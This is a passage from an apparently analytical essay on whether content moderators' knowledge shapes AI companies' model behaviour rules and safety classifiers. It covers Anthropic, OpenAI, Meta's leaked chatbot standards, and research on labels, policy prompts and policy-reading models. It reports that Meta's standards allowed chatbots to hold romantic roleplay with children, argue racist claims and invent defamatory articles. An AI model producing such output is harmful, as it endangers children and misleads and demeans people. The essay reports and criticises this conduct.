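Two OpenAI job advertisements suggest where a former moderator would fit. *Model Policy Manager*, for a post covering chemical and biological risks at $207,000 to $295,000 a year, calls for scientific expertise and extensive experience with policies for machine learning models. It doesn't call for experience as a moderator, though a similar post on harassment or fraud might. *Content Integrity Analyst* is aimed at experienced trust and safety staff, who would investigate complex cases and apply and develop the usage policy. The analysts belong to the company's support organization and the model policy team belongs to Safety Systems, so a moderator who took the analyst's job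 would still have to persuade another department to change the model's answers.

Moderators abroad face a further obstacle if the job is in San Francisco. The Berkman Klein Center notes that a December 2025 Washington Post story, which quoted Willner, reported new US scrutiny of visa applicants who had worked in content moderation.

Some frontline workers may move into AI work without changing employer. The vendor TaskUs claims in its *TrustCon 2025 takeaways* that trust and safety teams that used to remove posts now red team language models and adjust the models' filters. TaskUs has an interest in advertising this and doesn't specify how many of its own moderators do such work. Those who do would reach an AI company much more directly than Willner did, but what they could tell the client would still depend on the vendor's contract.

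## Company documents: whose knowledge enters the rules for model behavior

A company may hire people with moderation experience without asking them about the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of whom they do ask, and in 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which named the departments that had approved them. Such documents are good evidence of the kinds of expertise a company sought, or wanted the public to know it had sought, but much weaker evidence of who changed which rule, because companies choose what to publish and seldom include drafts.

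### One team at Anthropic

By Anthropic's account from August 2025, its Safeguards team includes engineers, data scientists and product staff as well as people who write policy, enforce it and investigate threats, jobs that platforms often split between departments. Someone who investigates misuse could therefore work alongside the person who can reword the rule, much as at FanBase. But other teams train Claude, and Safeguards has to reach agreement with them about how the model should behave. Safeguards could add what it learned about disguised drug sales to the usage policy on its own, but would still need to work with those teams to change Claude's answers.

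When monitoring or a test reveals harmful answers, Safeguards and the training teams can adjust the system prompt of a model already in use or update the reward model, which scores answers during training. The choice probably affects how much of a moderator's knowledge is kept. A system prompt can contain an exception word for word, though whoever next edits the prompt might delete it. Updating the reward model teaches Claude only a tendency to prefer some answers over others, so nobody can look up the exception later or check whether it is out of date.

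The team sorts possible harms into physical, psychological, economic and societal ones, plus harms to individual autonomy. It also considers how likely and widespread each kind of misuse would be. Its outside partners in policy vulnerability testing include experts in terrorism, radicalization, child safety and mental health.

The 2024 election banner is the only result of this testing that Anthropic describes from beginning to end. The tests with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, looked for outdated answers, which are predictable when a model's training data stops at a certain date. The banner linked to sources such as TurboVote, an online service for voters. Linking was probably better than retraining the model, because TurboVote's staff can correct a polling date the same day.

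The banner appeared on Claude.ai, though, so people using Claude inside another company's product presumably never saw it. Anthropic also doesn't report the prompts that exposed the problem, how often Claude got the answer wrong or whether anyone followed the link. The example shows that outside specialists can cause a change within a few months, but it reveals very little about how much of their knowledge went into that change. They may have explained which voting rules people most often get wrong, but a banner wouldn't include that information.

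Before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic also found in its own tests that people could use the tool to produce and distribute more spam. It developed new ways to detect this and gave itself the option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Moderators who had worked on spam would have been obvious people to ask about those signs, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

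ThroughLine, a company that specializes in online crisis support, advised Anthropic on where and how a model should respond in conversations about self-harm. Anthropic's Safeguards team passed the advice to the training team so that Claude would answer with more nuance, rather than refusing to talk or misreading what the user meant. This is the closest Anthropic's account comes to frontline experience, because crisis workers' job is to reply to people in distress. It's unclear whether the advice came from crisis workers or from ThroughLine's managers.

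Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, still lists policy vulnerability testing. It also mentions red teaming by outsiders, payments to people who find flaws in the classifiers, and an address for users' safety complaints. Anyone, including a moderator, can write to that address, but doing so is a poor substitute for meeting weekly.

### Who can change the Model Spec

OpenAI describes its procedure in more detail. Anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and many more give input from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications, global affairs and "other functions". A broad group from different departments approves the final text. Changes usually begin with public complaints, ambiguities that staff notice during testing, new safety policies or new products.

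A reviewer employed by OpenAI could therefore propose an exception and argue for it, but a reviewer employed by a vendor might not count as "anyone at OpenAI" and might not know that the process exists.

OpenAI also describes much of the writing as "translation", in which staff simplify and organize existing work on behavior, safety and policy. A reviewer's observation could easily enter through that earlier work and lose its details and the reviewer's name before it reached the Spec. The published text isn't meant to include every distinction OpenAI makes internally. It has few examples, and separate tests cover more of the unusual cases.

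The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The Spec now groups its guidance under five values, which call on a model to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency and show care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds a subsection on using context, such as earlier conversations, to understand what people intend.

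In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compares the new text with the old and complains that many of the new examples have answers that are never in doubt, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, reviewers could help, since they escalate difficult cases every day and remember some of them for years. OpenAI could reply that its harder cases are in its tests. Tests would be a better place for reviewers' knowledge anyway, because they can include hundreds of examples, too many for a readable policy.

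### Clinicians, advisers and teenagers

OpenAI has been most open about its sources on mental health. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practiced in 60 countries. Each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal replies, analyzing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, or giving general advice.

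OpenAI first defined and measured the problems, and outside experts reviewed its definitions and policies before it changed the model. Its detailed guides, called taxonomies, describe what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should and shouldn't respond. They resemble a platform's enforcement guidelines but also cover the model's reply. Specialists can contribute much more by writing ideal replies than by applying labels, because a psychiatrist's reply shows which worry to address first and what to leave unsaid.

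Clinicians then compared more than 1,800 replies and found that the new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o. The two models differ in many other ways, so the clinicians' advice can't explain all of the improvement. Some of the clinicians who judged the replies may also have helped define what a good reply was.

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings, clearly more than the roughly 50% expected if they had labeled replies "desirable" or "undesirable" at random. They still disagreed on about a quarter of the ratings, so medical training doesn't resolve every hard case. These figures aren't comparable with the 40% that Dave Willner reported for his colleagues at Facebook, so they don't show that clinicians are more consistent than moderators.

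OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to the Model Spec on the day of the announcement. The update extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and added a section discouraging language that could isolate users from other people. OpenAI said the update made longstanding goals more explicit, so the clinicians may have had more influence on how the model follows the rules than on the rules themselves.

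Specialists also influenced how ChatGPT uses a user's conversation history. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced safety summaries, short notes on earlier signs of danger that a model can consult in later conversations. Clinicians with expertise in areas such as forensic psychology and suicide prevention helped decide when the system should create a summary, how much history might be relevant and how long the model should consider it. In OpenAI's own tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

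Senior moderators on a platform's escalation team make similar decisions when they read an account's old messages to judge whether a threat is serious. OpenAI credits only the mental health professionals, though the moderators' experience would probably have been useful here, particularly for threats against other people.

OpenAI also consults people for reasons other than their qualifications. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, and changed the Model Spec in some places where their views differed from it. *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) describes plans to bring together teenagers, families and school psychologists because of their lived experience. Since OpenAI publicizes its conversations with teenagers, it would have little reason to hide similar ones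 with moderators, unless it was worried about questions over moderators' pay or working conditions.

### When advisers object

In October 2025 OpenAI set up an eight-member council on well-being and AI (Becker's Behavioral Health, *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*). Several members study how social media or other technology affects mental health, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). OpenAI had already asked some of the members which parental controls to build first and how to word a message telling parents that their teenager might be in distress. The council advises OpenAI, which remains responsible for the decisions.

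The difference became clear when OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. The council unanimously opposed it, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council expected some users to become emotionally dependent and minors to get around the age check. The second worry was reasonable, since OpenAI's age detection mistook about 12% of minors for adults.

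OpenAI carried on with the work, and when it delayed the launch again in March 2026, it cited other priorities (Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*). It later postponed the feature indefinitely but still intended to release it. The warning may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI didn't say so. MegaTech's policy group had likewise listened to Max Breen and kept its rule on blackface. The council had far more prestige than Breen, and its objections became public, but neither had a vote.

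Following the experts' advice doesn't guarantee that a product works, either. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, based on more than 4,000 prompts, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. Some protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, the parent received no alert. The council's advice on how to word alerts couldn't help a parent who never received one. Someone who had run a reporting queue might have asked earlier what would trigger an alert.

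### Meta's 200 pages

Meta never meant to publish its standards, so they contain detail that the other companies' accounts leave out. Horwitz reported for Reuters in August 2025 on an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which chatbot behavior to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

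The standards sorted sample answers and pictures into acceptable and unacceptable, and the differences between the two were often small. If a user asked for "kids fighting", the model was allowed to draw a boy punching a girl in the face but not to make a realistic picture of one girl impaling another. It could show someone threatening a woman with a chainsaw, as long as there was no attack. It should refuse to draw Taylor Swift naked. If a user asked for a picture of her topless with her hands over her breasts, it could draw her holding an enormous fish instead.

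The standards also allowed much worse responses. Chatbots could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, although they could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. On request, they could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. They could also invent an article saying that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as they added that the claim was untrue.

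Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt with children or engage them in romantic roleplay. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said those passages were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, and he acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had pointed out, and it declined to share the new version. It later added rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

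### A removal line is a poor guide to writing

Anyone who has used an enforcement guideline would recognize the layout. Moderators need to know where the line for removal is, and examples just on either side of it help thousands of them reach the same decision. Posts that stay up can be stupid or cruel, but the platform didn't write them and isn't recommending them by leaving them up.

Meta's standards used "acceptable" in much the same way, for answers that weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". This makes sense for a post someone else wrote, but a chatbot writes its own answers. If contractors mark a barely tolerable answer as acceptable and the company uses their marks in training, the model could learn to write more answers like it. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor whom Horwitz interviewed, was puzzled that Meta allowed some of this material. She thought that producing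 troubling content was "clearly a different question", morally and technically, from letting a user post it.

The passage on race illustrates the difference. A platform might leave up a racist argument because it breaks no written rule, or because other users are rebutting it. When a user asks a chatbot for the same argument, no post exists yet, and the company's own product would be writing it.

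Still, the format isn't the whole problem. The Model Spec also puts good and bad answers side by side, but OpenAI intends its good answers to show the tone and style it wants. Meta's fish example is similar, since it gives the model something harmless to draw. Model guidelines could keep the paired examples if they separated answers worth imitating from those that merely break no rule.

By Stone's account, the passages about children also contradicted Meta's own policies, so they weren't close calls that a better layout would have settled. In Lindsay Blackwell's workshops, platform staff had complained of a similar gap between a company's policy and the instructions reviewers work from. Moderators who handle grooming reports would probably have noticed the contradiction quickly, because abusers often start by flattering a child. It's unknown whether any of them saw the document, or whether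 any contractor who used it complained. Meta has one of the world's largest moderation operations, so its moderation staff may well have influenced the format, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove it.

### Whether anyone credits frontline reviewers

None of these documents names frontline moderators as contributors to the rules.

| Document | Whom it names | Nearest mention of frontline reviewers |
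|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on its Safeguards team | Outside experts in terrorism, radicalization, child safety and mental health; ThroughLine | "Human review", as a check on automated grading and as part of enforcement |
| OpenAI on the Model Spec | Staff from at least eight departments; the public | Unspecified "other functions" |
| OpenAI on sensitive conversations | Psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors | None |
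| OpenAI on its council | Researchers in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction | None |
| Meta's standards, as Horwitz describes them | Legal, public policy and engineering staff, who approved them | Contractors, who apply them |

Child safety follows the same pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) proposes changes to US child protection rather than rules for a model. It credits the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), state attorneys general and Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse. Moderators send NCMEC many of the reports it receives, so some of their knowledge may have reached the blueprint indirectly.

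The strength of this silence as evidence depends on how likely a company would be to mention moderators it had consulted. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that moderators contributed. If a company that had consulted them would mention it 30% of the time, silence should lower the reader's estimate to about 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85). If the company would mention it 80% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 17% (0.10 ÷ 0.60).

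The lower figure, 30%, seems about right for informal influence. Companies rarely name the employees who suggested an exception, and Anthropic's enforcement staff could include several former moderators without any public page mentioning it. Vendors' confidentiality agreements make public credit even less likely. For a formal consultation program, 80% seems more realistic, because OpenAI has announced its work with clinicians, its council and its public survey. So it's fairly unlikely that any of these companies had a large program for consulting moderators about model behavior, but quite possible that individual moderators changed particular rules. Several documents from one company that don't mention moderators are only slightly stronger evidence than a single one, since the same communications staff may well have had a say in all of them.

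Private documents would be better evidence. The programmer Simon Willison considers confidential standards like Meta's some of the best documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave (Willison (2025)). In August 2025, US Senator Josh Hawley demanded that Meta hand over every draft and marked-up version of its standards, along with its guidelines for people who evaluate answers and a list of known gaps and exceptions (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). Such drafts could show a reviewer's comment on a rule and how the wording changed afterward.

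### The case for asking specialists instead

Companies have good reasons to consult clinicians before moderators about suicide. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and a bad reply could contribute to a death. Clinicians train for such conversations and, unlike most moderators, often find out how people are doing afterwards. Qualifications also give a company or court some way to check an adviser's competence, whereas a moderator's accuracy score may show only how closely the moderator followed a guideline.

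Specialists may also know things that moderators could not learn from reviewing content. A researcher who studies terrorist groups can explain why a symbol matters, while a moderator may know only that it is on the list.

The argument is weaker for recognizing people who don't want to be recognized. Clinicians mostly meet people who have come for help or been sent by relatives, so they could easily miss a phrase that their patients would never use in front of them. Some kinds of abuse, such as fake job offers, also have no obvious profession to consult, and moderators who have removed thousands of these offers may be the closest thing to specialists.

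None of the documents compares what clinicians and moderators would contribute to the same rule. For self-harm, moderators could supply realistic messages, including ones in coded language, and clinicians could write the replies. OpenAI's clinicians wrote ideal replies to a set of prompts, but OpenAI doesn't say who wrote the prompts.

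## Classifier experiments: what survives in labels and in written policies

Companies have published much more technical detail about their safety classifiers than about who influenced their models' behavior policies. Readers can use the classifier papers to trace how a reviewer's judgement gets into the software and which parts of it are lost. Developers can train a classifier on thousands of labels, or write a policy and have a language model apply it.

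### Learning a rule from its results

To train a classifier on labels, developers have it predict whether a post breaks a rule, compare the prediction with the reviewer's label, and adjust the classifier slightly to make that label more likely. After many thousands of examples, it can score posts that nobody has labeled. But the training examples don't include the rule itself, so a classifier given the poppy video, the account name and the label "delete" could learn to rely on the name or on the poppies.

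*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the system OpenAI built in 2022 to detect harmful text in what people sent to its models and in the models' replies. Reviewers labeled text using a taxonomy of five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), with finer categories for severity and context. One of these was for hateful remarks that someone quotes in order to comment on them. But the classifier learned to predict only eight categories, all of them violations, so its training labels didn't distinguish these quotations from any other text that wasn't hateful, such as a recipe.

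OpenAI's vendors supplied the annotators. The team held regular calibration sessions to discuss edge cases and posts on which annotators and OpenAI's own auditors disagreed, then added clearer definitions and more examples to the instructions. This is a rare documented case of an AI company changing its written rules because vendor workers had difficulty with them. Markov and colleagues don't report whether any annotators had been moderators, or how often annotators were right when they disagreed with auditors.

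Most of what people send to a language model is harmless, so useful examples are hard to find. Only 0.04% of the prompts OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of them would find about four. OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. It selected some examples at random, some that the classifier scored as likely violations, and some that the classifier was least sure about. In a test, this produced 10 to 22 times as many violating examples as random sampling.

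Active learning also limits what reviewers can teach the classifier, because they are least likely to see the posts on which it most needs correcting. If the current version confidently classifies a new kind of drug advertisement as harmless, reviewers will see it only if it is in the random portion.

Some of the early mistakes made by OpenAI's classifier show the problem with labels that don't include reasons. One version rated the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Another tended to treat "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful. Any reviewer could have explained that the threat or insult was the hateful part, but the label had no place for that explanation. The team added 69,000 artificial examples, many of which used the same insult with a group of people and with an object such as a blanket. These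 examples improved the detection of hate, but the team could not remove the bias entirely.

Markov and colleagues warn that classifiers sometimes oversimplify difficult decisions. They expect this to harm marginalized people most, because an unweighted majority vote among annotators can override their opinions.

### Two reviewers who agree on 90% of posts

Companies often judge label quality by how often reviewers agree, but this can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers look at the same 100 posts. Each flags five, but never the same one. They disagree about 10 posts and agree that the other 90 are fine, so their agreement rate is 90%, even though they haven't agreed on a single violation.

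Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the reviewers' agreement with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both reviewers flagged 5% of posts at random, they would both flag 0.25% of them (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95). Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these reviewers agreed slightly less than they would have by chance. If they had flagged four of the same posts and one different post each, their agreement would have risen only from 90% to 98%, but kappa would have risen from about −0.05 to about 0.79.

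OpenAI's auditors had a similar problem, because an annotator who marked everything as harmless would have been right nearly every time. So for each category, they checked 10 posts that annotators had flagged and 10 that the classifier had rated as likely violations.

Kappa, like Dave Willner's 40% agreement figure from Facebook, measures only consistency, so two reviewers who misread the same slang in the same way would have a kappa of 1.

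Majority voting can even remove correct answers from the data. In another invented case, a platform has ten reviewers, of whom two understand a particular dialect. It sends each post to three reviewers chosen at random and keeps the majority's label. There are 120 possible panels:

| Dialect speakers on the panel | Number of panels | Likely label for a threat in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 8 | Violation |
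| One | 56 | Harmless, because the other two outvote the speaker |
| None | 56 | Harmless |

Only about 7% of panels have a majority who understand the post. Larger panels are worse, since two speakers can never be a majority of five. The two speakers could also have the lowest accuracy scores on the team, because the company would count each correct answer that lost the vote as a mistake. The calculation assumes that everyone else misreads the threat in the same way. The odds would improve if moderators could skip posts they didn't understand, but a moderator with a speed target has little reason to do that.

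### Predicting each reviewer instead of the majority

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a classifier that keeps reviewers' disagreements. The paper cites earlier research that measured a toxic-comment classifier by ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The classifier scored 0.95 when the researchers compared it with the majority's answer, but 0.73 when they took proper account of people outside the majority.

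Jury learning predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts what each customer will like. The user chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women divided equally between four ethnic groups. The software picks matching annotators at random, predicts their ratings, repeats this with other juries of the same make-up, and combines the results. It can also show how many of these juries would have decided differently. The user can choose different juries for different subjects, for example by giving members of a religion more seats when a comment is about that religion.

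Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries of annotators. Nonwhite annotators' share of the seats was 2.9 times their share of the original dataset, and nonbinary annotators' share was 31.5 times as large. These juries changed the classifier's decision on 14% of comments. The model predicted individual jurors' ratings more accurately than a standard classifier did, with an average error of 0.62 points instead of 1.05.

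The 14% measures how many decisions changed, not how many improved. Improvement is hard to measure because comments that divide people may have no agreed right answer. But the experiment used moderators' knowledge of whose opinion to trust on a given subject, which neither labels nor guidelines normally contain. In the dialect example, a moderator could give speakers of the dialect two of the three seats for every post written in it.

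That would work only if the company had recorded who spoke the dialect and kept each person's labels. A company that saved only the majority's answer couldn't reconstruct the individual votes. Even with complete records, the model would predict jurors' decisions without their reasons, and its predictions would reflect how they judged posts when they did the labeling. If a juror has since learned that rain clouds are a threat, the model would still predict a vote to leave them up.

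### Finding the gaps in a written policy

By 2023, language models could follow written instructions well enough for OpenAI to try giving them the policy itself. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), whose acknowledgements include Willner, describes a way to improve the policy's text. Policy experts write a guideline and use it to label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its choice, look for ambiguity in the guideline and rewrite it. They repeat the process until they are satisfied.

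Suppose the guideline bans "posts that offer illegal drugs for sale", and the experts label the poppy video as a violation. GPT-4 labels it harmless, explaining that the video shows flowers and offers nothing. The experts realize they had been counting the account name as part of the post without writing that down, so they add it to the guideline. In the next round, GPT-4 flags a concert video from a band with "Opium" in its name, and the experts add an exception for names that don't advertise drugs.

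The loop recovers what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could put into words but haven't. It works because colleagues in the same office share assumptions that the model can get only from the text. A new employee could also notice that an assumption is missing from the text, but only once, because they would share it after hearing the explanation.

OpenAI says this cuts the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours, but it gives no measurements of accuracy. The loop relies on policy experts to choose and label the examples. OpenAI lists less work for human moderators among the benefits, and wants people to concentrate on the edge cases most useful for improving policies. Moderators would be good at choosing those cases, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to consult them.

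### When the wording changes and the meaning doesn't

In the older system, annotators gave feedback on draft policies as well as producing labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, describes them inventing scenarios to test a draft, exploring edge cases and telling the policy's writers what was unclear. A company that gives its policy directly to a language model can do without annotators, but it could easily lose their feedback too.

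Palla and colleagues tested how much a policy's presentation affects how a model applies it. With help from moderators from a music platform, they assembled 2,115 labeled playlist requests. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, definitions of six categories, such as hate and self-harm, and asked it to sort the requests. They then rewrote the definitions in several styles while keeping the meaning almost the same.

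A version of the policy with headings and bullet points was the most accurate, and a wordy version was the least. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had almost identical accuracy, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but the model labeled some requests differently depending on which one it had read. A change in the policy's punctuation might therefore determine whether a user gets a playlist or has the request blocked.

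Palla and colleagues also added new facts and examples to the policy in stages, as a platform might over several years. Accuracy generally rose, though more in some categories than others, whereas adding words that repeated the existing policy had lowered it. This suggests that adding moderators' exceptions to a policy could help, and that an editor should keep the explanation of each one short.

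The researchers worry that experts will start writing the rules that models process best instead of the ones a platform needs. For example, a policy writer might drop an exception for satire because the model keeps misapplying it. They recommend keeping a library of difficult real cases, including satire and regional references, and testing each new version of the policy on it. They also propose a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change and the reason for it. Such a record could have preserved Max Breen's argument about blackface at MegaTech if it had included proposals the company rejected.

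Spotify's test used one small model that companies have since replaced with much better ones, so the size of the effects is probably out of date. The result is still a good reason to test a policy in several wordings before relying on it.

### Models trained to read any policy

Developers have since trained models specifically to apply policies that were not in their training data. In October 2025, OpenAI released two that anyone can download, both called gpt-oss-safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models take the policy and the post as input, write out their reasoning and then give a decision.

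Labels are still important, but for a different purpose. OpenAI developed the method in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding decisions that matched those of human experts. The experts' labels taught the tool how to apply policies in general. This could preserve some of the experts' skill in reading a rule, though OpenAI doesn't say who the experts were.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to apply several policies to each item and match the golden set on all of them. The larger safeguard model did so 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was trained from, so the extra training helped a lot. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because a single mistake fails the whole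 item. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would match all five only about 47% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly on complex risks. Polanyi would have expected this, since reviewers' decisions can reflect distinctions that nobody has managed to write down. But if the same kind of reviewer labeled the test data, a classifier can also score well by learning the reviewers' shared habits, including the bad ones.

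OpenAI warns that the written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. A moderator who reads it might spot a misunderstanding, but can't assume that the reasoning accurately explains the decision.

Checking every message against a policy is slow and takes a lot of computing power. For subjects such as self-harm and biology, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant material, which Safety Reasoner then examines. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of the total computing power. If the fast classifier misses a coded phrase, the message never reaches the model that applies the policy, even if the policy explains the code.

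### CoPE and contradictory policies

Zentropi, the company Willner co-founded, took a different approach and trained its model CoPE on policies that contradict each other (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, *CoPE*, 2025). A mildly insulting post might violate a strict hate speech policy but be acceptable under one that bans only violent threats. A model that relies on a general sense of what hate speech looks like will get one of these cases wrong, so CoPE has to use the policy to get both right.

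The team wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, including drug sales and harassment, then wrote stricter and looser versions of each. For some subjects, it also wrote versions that differed in only one definition, such as whether a particular group was protected. The first CoPE model was trained on about 60,000 labels, according to ROOST, an organization that promotes open safety tools.

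To find unclear wording, the team used a method it calls binocular labeling. A language model rephrased each policy without changing the meaning, and an AI labeling tool then applied both versions to the same posts. Where the labels differed, people studied the posts and clarified the policy. The team repeated this until the two sets of labels nearly matched. This method can't show that a policy is clear but wrong. At that stage people did not examine posts that received the same label under both versions, so an error common to both would probably have survived.

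The team also avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. This makes training much cleaner but excludes a lot of what moderators do. For example, the umbrella comment is a threat only because of what the stranger means by it. CoPE could apply a rule banning mentions of umbrellas in that town, but the rule would have to specify everything that mattered.

CoPE's training discourages it from filling gaps in a policy with common sense. This makes its decisions predictable for policy writers, but an exception that experienced moderators apply without thinking will be lost unless somebody writes it into the policy.

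Zentropi released a second version, CoPE-B, in May 2026. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* compares it with other models on the company's own test set. The scores are F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged posts that break the policy) with recall (the share of violating posts that the model flags).

| Subject | CoPE-B | GPT-5.4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
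| Self-harm | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Hate speech | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Sexual content | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Toxic speech | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Drugs | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Violence | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Harassment | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

CoPE-B is far cheaper to run than GPT-5.4, so even a tie would be impressive. But its lead depends on toxic speech, without which GPT-5.4 would average 0.81 and CoPE-B just under that. Zentropi's toxicity policy is unusually narrow, covering only rudeness toward other people in the conversation. GPT-5.4 caught every violation but also flagged many posts that the policy allowed, as if it were applying a broader definition of toxicity. Contradictory training should prevent this mistake, so the result is good evidence for the method, though CoPE's developers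 wrote both the training policies and the test.

The smaller differences mean little. For example, every recall score for drugs is consistent with a test with only 30 violating posts, where one post would change recall by more than three points. Harassment is among the three lowest-scoring subjects for all four models, perhaps because it depends so much on how the people involved know each other. Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether CoPE's earlier weakness on harassment came from inconsistent data or from the difficulty of the subject.

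CoPE gives a yes or no with no explanation, so a moderator who disagrees with a decision has to guess which sentence in the policy caused it. Zentropi has optimized CoPE only for US English.

### Exceptions are harder than rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, tests whether models can apply rules that modify other rules, an important skill for using moderators' knowledge. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots with three policies. The simplest policies contain about 16 independent rules. The next add exceptions and conditions, such as a stricter requirement for users who mention a deadline. The hardest have a similar structure but use invented concepts that the policy defines. The model has to list exactly the rules that a conversation breaks, usually five to seven.

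| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Getting the whole list right is a stricter test than a company needs if it is only deciding whether to block a message, so the comparison within the table is more informative than the scores themselves. OpenAI's safeguard model almost never produced a perfect list when given all the exceptions at once, but succeeded 42.3% of the time when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context. It could apply many of the exceptions but could not keep track of them all. A company could get much better results from the same policy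 by dividing it up, although it would have to pay for many more checks.

When a policy included exceptions, most models' errors came mainly from those exceptions. A common mistake was to apply an exception because of a single phrase, ignoring details that ruled it out. In the umbrella case, a policy might excuse jokes from the boy's friends, and a model might excuse a threat from the stranger because he calls the boy "mate". Even when a moderator's exception is written into the policy, a model may not apply it as the moderator would.

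The hardest policies pose a problem similar to that of a new local code. A model that reads "in this town, an umbrella means a beating" has to use that definition instead of what it has learned about umbrellas. The low scores suggest that a definition alone may not be enough, though newer models probably score higher. In a smaller test, a tool for working through the policy in steps raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on policies with exceptions from 33.3% to 41.1%.

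Language models wrote SafePyramid's conversations and policies, and a majority vote among three models determined the correct answers. Human experts checked a sample and agreed with more than 90% of the answers in it. The test is therefore a better measure of whether models can keep track of complicated rules than of whether they judge real abuse well.

### Whether moderators can still correct the policy

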